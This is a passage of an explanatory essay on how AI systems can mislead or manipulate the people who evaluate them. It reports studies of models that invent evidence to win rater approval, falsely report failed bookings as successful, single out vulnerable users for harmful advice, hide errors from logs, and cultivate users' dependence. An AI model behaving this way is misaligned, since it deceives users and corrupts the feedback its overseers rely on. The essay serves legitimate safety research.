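Sometimes the AI does best by revealing more. In one example, it installs software with a 50 per cent chance of success, and can turn on logging to show the user whether the installation worked. She can then run an experiment, which scores 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing and score 0. Without the log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so she does nothing. With the log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and averages 0.5. So the AI turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

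Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which an AI may have a reason to hide things.

**The AI knows something it can't say.** A user lists which of a program's ten versions are available. The AI knows which ones are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove versions from her list. In every optimal pair of policies for the user and the AI, the AI removes incompatible versions, even though each removal counts as interference.

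This is consistent with the standard theorem that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, if one looks at the AI's whole policy. A user who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the shortened list which ones will run, which she couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. Roughly, if the AI switched to a more informative policy with the same effects on the world, the human could ignore the extra information and lose nothing.

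The theorem requires the human to act optimally, which may mean using an unnatural code. It also counts what she could infer if she knew the AI's policy. But residents who don't know why two sites are missing from the brochure can't learn anything from their absence.

If the AI can send messages freely, it can tell the user which versions are compatible, and some optimal pair then avoids interference even in single actions. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice when an AI can send text, because real messages take time to read and people and AIs may misunderstand each other.

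**The AI wants to learn what someone values.** A user is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing. She slightly prefers one brand of processor, but she cares much more about whether a computer is built for graphics. Later the AI will have to choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for her. It doesn't know her preferences, so it falsely describes one of the two current computers as a graphics computer and watches which she picks.

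In the version with payoffs, her favourite brand is worth 1 now and the right kind of computer is worth 10 later. If each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way, an honest description gives her 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. The false description gives her 10 later but an average of only 0.5 now, because she may end up with the wrong brand. The AI misleads her because this total, 10.5, is higher.

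She could avoid this by using her choice between the two ordinary computers as a code for her preference about graphics, but nobody would do that without arranging it beforehand. Letting only the AI send messages doesn't help, since she is the one who knows her preference. If both can send messages, some optimal pair of strategies has her choose naturally and the AI describe the computers honestly.

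This case matters most for an AI that is trying to find out what is right. An AI can withhold information about the world without corrupting evidence about values, or do the reverse. The false description gives the user wrong beliefs about two computers but doesn't change her values, so her choice is still excellent evidence of them. Flattery may leave all her factual beliefs correct and still make her answer worthless as evidence. A direct learner's wish for good evidence therefore counts against the flattery but in favour of the false description. In the valley, it might announce an invented plan to move the cemetery to see who protests, because the mourners' distress would be real evidence of what they value.

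**People make mistakes.** The third reason can arise even if neither side has private information. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual or a short summary. Both identify the better setting, but only the manual includes how much better it is. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so she makes more mistakes when less is at stake.

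With the manual, she picks the better setting almost every time if it is worth 7, but only about 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1, so she gets about 3.862 on average. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, and picks it about 98 per cent of the time, which raises her average to about 3.928. She does better because she takes more care when the setting is worth only 1 and she doesn't know it. The gain is small, and the manual is better for a user who chooses almost at random. But letting the two sides exchange messages wouldn't remove the motive, because neither has private information to report.

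### A game with hidden products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated the trade-off between guiding people and depriving them of information. A human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first quality of each product, and the AI sees the second quality of some of them. The AI can hide up to four products from her, and she then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting and varied how consistently she picks the product that looks best to her.

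When the person chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products, effectively making the choice for her. Hiding too many products wasted her knowledge when she chose more consistently. If the AI had no private observations, hiding things only lowered the payoff, and the more it could see, the more reason it had to hide things.

The average payoffs at the extremes follow from the rules of the game. A perfect chooser here always takes the product with the highest quality she can see.

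| Products hidden | Random chooser, AI sees 2 | Perfect chooser, AI sees 0 | Perfect chooser, AI sees 2 | Perfect chooser, AI sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Even if the human chooses perfectly, an AI that sees only two of the second qualities should hide one product. However, the human in this game can't receive advice, and she doesn't take into account that the AI has hidden something. The simulation involved no real people and covers only one simple game, so it is weak evidence of how often a real assistant would face such a choice.

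All of this interference benefits the human, and Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all of it is bad. They suggest that future systems could make it clear when they are hiding something and let users override it. Many people would welcome the shortened list of programs and the summary, but fewer would want the invented plan for the cemetery.

### Wouldn't the fixed responses forbid it?

A defender of the rightness-seeking AI can reply that the calculations omit the wrongness of manipulation. If people as they were on 1 January had considered an AI that interrogated them, flattered them before a vote or invented plans to upset them, they would surely have disapproved. Those acts are therefore wrong under the rigidified definition, and an AI that wants to do what is right has a moral reason to avoid them, whatever it would learn or gain.

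This is a good reply, and unlike any argument about evidence, it covers all the motives at once. It also works even if the AI isn't very sure that manipulation would score badly. In the vote, an AI that is 99 per cent confident gains about 0.4 by persuading people instead of showing them the map. It should not manipulate the vote if it thinks there is at least a 2 or 3 per cent chance that the fixed responses would score doing so at −20.

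But the AI acts on its *estimate* of the fixed responses, so their condemnation of manipulation restrains it only to the extent that the estimate includes it. Suppose every reward function in the AI's prior scores dams, water and houses, and none scores how the AI won the vote. The AI would then give the condemnation a probability of zero, however strongly the fixed responses condemned manipulation. In an assistance game, the reward can depend on the AI's own actions as well as their results, so it can include a penalty for manipulation, but someone has to put reward functions with that penalty in the prior.

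Fully updated deference makes the gap harder to repair. People have little need to correct the AI on this point if its estimate contains the condemnation, but if the estimate leaves it out, the AI may have stopped accepting correction by the time anyone notices.

Early on, an AI with a broad prior could honestly ask people whether it may manipulate them. The answer is very valuable because it bears on almost everything the AI will do later. However, the AI has to choose how to ask before it knows the answer, so it might interrogate someone to find out whether interrogation is wrong. The designers can reduce this danger by giving a high prior probability to the claim that such methods are wrong. Old laws against fraud, blackmail and forced testimony are good evidence for doing so.

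An AI that maximizes its total score will accept the −20 for a condemned act if the act gains it more than that. If the vote covered a hundred dams at once, persuading people would gain it about 40, so it would persuade them. Perhaps the fixed responses would support this in an emergency, as many people think it right to lie to save a life. In that case, the AI is following its definition correctly, and the definition doesn't require it to leave people's judgement alone. But if the people of the first of January would have condemned the act whatever the number of dams, a fixed penalty misrepresents their view. The designers could instead tell the AI never to do anything that it thinks is probably wrong. That rule would exclude the manipulation for any number of dams, but only if the AI already thought the manipulation more likely wrong than right, so a 3 per cent suspicion would no longer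 be enough to stop it.

The AI's estimate is likely to be weakest for methods of influence that nobody had encountered before the date. For example, the AI might discover that showing voters true facts in a particular order wins nearly every vote. The old laws against fraud concern false statements, so they are poor evidence of whether the residents would condemn this method. The residents' dispositions towards it may be definite, but an AI that puts the chance of their condemning it at 1 per cent will use it.

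## Do today's AI systems influence the judgements they are trained on?

The imaginary AI in the valley calculates what it would gain from manipulation. The way developers train an existing system can lead it to influence people's judgement without making any such calculation.

A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at a language model's outputs and say which of two is better, or whether one is correct. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate these judgements, and then adjusts the language model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

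Suppose a model can answer hard questions in two styles and gets half of them right in either style. Evaluators approve 90 per cent of its right answers in both styles. They approve 30 per cent of its wrong answers when it writes plainly, but 60 per cent when it adds confident quotations. Overall approval is then 60 per cent for the plain style and 75 per cent for the style with quotations, so training favours the quotations even though they don't make the answers more correct. This can happen without the model planning to mislead anyone, because training reinforces whatever raises approval, whether or not the approval is deserved.

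Training on human feedback resembles a riggable learning process, because the AI's behaviour affects the judgements of what counts as good. The resemblance is closest when developers keep collecting feedback on the latest version of the model. If they fit the reward model once and then freeze it, the AI's later outputs can't change it, but the AI can still exploit the mistakes that the reward model learned from human raters.

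The AI systems in the experiments below pursued approval or followed an instruction to persuade. None of them was trying to discover anyone's fixed responses. The experiments are still relevant because an AI trying to find out what is right would have to use the same sort of human judgements as evidence.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real evaluators. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering model. One was trained to predict people's verdicts on this task, and the other to predict general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit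 a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, which is much the same way their evaluators checked programs.

They then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the model had chosen the right answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correct verdicts earned them more money.

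| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed.

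Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and its argument could switch from one answer to the other. After training, the model argued consistently for the wrong answer and made up statistics that evaluators found convincing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs could pass all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the dataset's full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the untrained model's program tended to fail the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's did not.

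The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a flawed reward is a better explanation than laziness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

They also tried to detect the problem with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One kind of probe had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

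The evaluators had a few minutes each, and the models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how often today's systems mislead people. But the evaluators were new to these models, and the students' tests had not been used in training, so whatever the models had learned about getting past human checks also worked on new people and new tests.

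### Learning whom to mislead

A model can exploit more when it is trained on users' thumbs-up ratings than on paid evaluators' ratings, because the conversation reveals something about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on such ratings over repeated rounds, each using reactions to the latest version. They prompted other language models to play the users and react as certain people might.

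In one setting, users wanted help with a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. This is close to the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, in which the AI gains by first changing the person who scores it. Williams and colleagues concede that the second setting is unrealistic.

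The study's most worrying result comes from conversations that resembled therapy. Most of the simulated users gave sensible feedback, but 2 per cent rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to recognize those users from clues about their character, and it encouraged them but gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

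The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which could reassure a developer wrongly.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

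When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its output, so this isn't clear evidence that the model planned to manipulate the user. It may equally have learned the behaviour first and a flattering explanation for it afterwards.

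Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react, the experiment can't show how many real users reward harmful advice. It does show that if a few do, training can teach an AI to single them out. An AI that surveyed the valley would also meet a few residents who are easily led, and a check on its average conduct could easily miss how it treated them.

### Evaluators who see only the log

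Evaluators who reason sensibly can still give mistaken feedback if they see only part of what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. In its example, the evaluator reads a log of the results of a software installation. The AI can run the installation normally, skip it, or run it with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5 and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation. If she assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure, she values the empty log at −6*p*, which is better than −5 unless *p* is above about 83 per cent. So even an evaluator who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an empty log means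 a hidden failure will teach the AI to hide its errors.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and an evaluator who distrusts the lack of a message teaches the AI to fill the log with details she would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues describe two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI scores better by making people overestimate it. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare a policy that looks best to the evaluators but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. If what evaluators see depends in a fixed way on what happened, the first policy must commit at least one of the two faults relative to the second. Here the AI hides things because training rewards how its behaviour looks to evaluators, but Emmons and colleagues found that an AI might also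 hide things because doing so really helps the user.

The natural repair is to tell the learning algorithm what evaluators believe when they see each log. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, the standard method never found the best policy. The repaired method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the test where it failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the AI had used the setting that hides errors. The algorithm therefore couldn't learn how the evaluator would score each outcome, however much feedback it received.

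The repair also needs an accurate account of the evaluator's beliefs, which is part of the likelihood model that a direct learner needs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, a small error in the account of her beliefs causes only a small error in the scores the algorithm infers.

### How well can an AI persuade?

In those studies, influence was a by-product of training. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much influence current models have when told to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a human, an AI told to persuade them or, for comparison, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

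The human persuaders had strong incentives, with most of the groups competing for prizes of up to £1,000. One group had come through a tournament of 1,154 online workers. Another consisted of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and who chose the topics and researched them for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
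|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and its lead in the first, measured the same way, was 6.0 points. Coaching may have helped a little, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

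The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

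If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a resident's agreement after such a conversation is weak evidence, much like the persuaded person's yes in the dam example.

The effect extended to money, at least in small amounts. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

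But most of the influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered about their policy views, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A designer who suspected that an AI had persuaded the people in the valley could therefore learn something by asking them again later. That wouldn't help if the AI kept talking to them in the meantime, and no participant in this study had repeated conversations meant to maintain the effect.

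The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI had been instructed to persuade. So the study measures how well these models can influence opinions, but not how often they do so without being asked.

### Do moral judgements move too?

Agreement with a policy is only loosely connected to a moral verdict. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) examines moral judgement directly. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot prompted to shift their judgements and others with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made some judgements stricter and others more lenient, while the control changed nothing. The participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

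In this study the effect grew over time. The shifts were between about 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations at first, and between about 1.0 and 2.1 during a two-week follow-up. These effects are very large, but the sample was very small, and small samples often produce inflated estimates. The growth doesn't contradict the fading that Hackenburg's team found, since two weeks is much shorter than five months. The shift also didn't extend to how severely people wanted to punish the acts, so it was narrower than the title suggests.

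When a chatbot changes someone's moral judgement, the new judgement isn't necessarily worse, because the chatbot might have pointed out something the person would have accepted in conditions C. But the way people take moral advice gives some reason to doubt this explanation. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that participants trusted human advisers more than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas. In another of the paper's experiments, an AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although obviously absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People seemed to check that the advice was good enough and then defer to it.

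It may be common for people to be influenced by AI moral advice even when they have little trust in it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarizes research with 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

An older experiment, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, gives a reason to doubt that all this influence is moral progress. ChatGPT argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. If people follow its advice in both cases, some of them are moving away from the right answer, whichever that is. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both their adviser and the advice, so it may not apply to less attentive readers.

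These experiments compare people's judgements with what the same people said earlier, or with what others said after different advice. None establishes what participants would have said if they had been fully informed and calm. They show that an AI can disturb the evidence about moral dispositions, but not whether it has changed the dispositions themselves.

### An adviser that people come to rely on

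One conversation may wear off, but many people consult the same system every day. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. After each message it becomes

(1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades without encouragement. Someone who asks for driving directions every day may stop checking them, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

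In each round the adviser either *answers*, giving the most helpful reply, or *cultivates*, sending a slightly less useful message that makes the person more dependent. Its reward is the person's approval. Cultivating lowers approval by *c* in that round, but a person who relies on the adviser questions it less, so approval also includes a bonus of α × ε. A developer who saw the ratings rise could easily think the advice was improving.

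Oberman gives an example with *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01, α = 1 and no fading. The adviser discounts each later round by a factor of 0.95, and the person's reliance starts at 0. If the adviser cultivates in the first round, it loses 0.1 at once and raises reliance by 0.01. It then collects an extra 0.01 in every later round, which is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᴺ⁻¹)

over a session of N rounds. For fifteen rounds the sum is about 0.097, less than the 0.1 it gave up, so the best policy is always to answer. For sixteen rounds it is about 0.102, so the best policy is to cultivate first.

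The switch at sixteen rounds is small, because only the first message is worth sending and it raises reliance to just 1 per cent. But if the relationship has no end, the same adviser should cultivate for 64 rounds in a row, until the person follows it about 47 per cent of the time. The adviser's reward is the same in both cases, so a developer who tested it only in short sessions would never see it cultivate.

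The model also suggests which safeguards would help. One obvious check, carried out at launch, is that no single message can move the person's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance allows. Every message passes this check for ever, because the level itself rises. Oberman considers two stronger measures:

- A fixed cap on reliance, which the conversation can't alter, limits how much control the person can lose. The adviser may still want to push reliance up to the cap.
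- A regular reset, which wipes the memory of the relationship, removes the reason to cultivate if it comes early enough (every fifteen rounds in the example). It doesn't limit how much influence a very persuasive adviser can gain within one session.

Neither measure undoes what the adviser has already led the person to do. A cap restricts good advice as well as bad, and a reset discards useful memory.

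This model is theoretical, and nobody has measured η or α for a real assistant. It also leaves out changes in what the person wants, which matter most for evidence about rightness. The adviser in the model seeks approval, whereas an AI that aimed at the fixed responses would gain nothing from approval itself. Once it was confident, though, such an AI could use people's reliance on it to get its dams built.

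A cap's effectiveness depends on who enforces it, and Oberman points out that the institutions that would do so consist of people who use AI advisers themselves.
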